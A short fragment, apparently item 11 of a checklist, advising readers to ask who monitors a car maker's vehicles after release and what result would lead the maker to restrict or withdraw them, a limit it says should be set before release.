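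11. Ask who watches the results once the car is in service, and which result would make the maker restrict the cars or take them off the road. The maker should have written that limit down before release.
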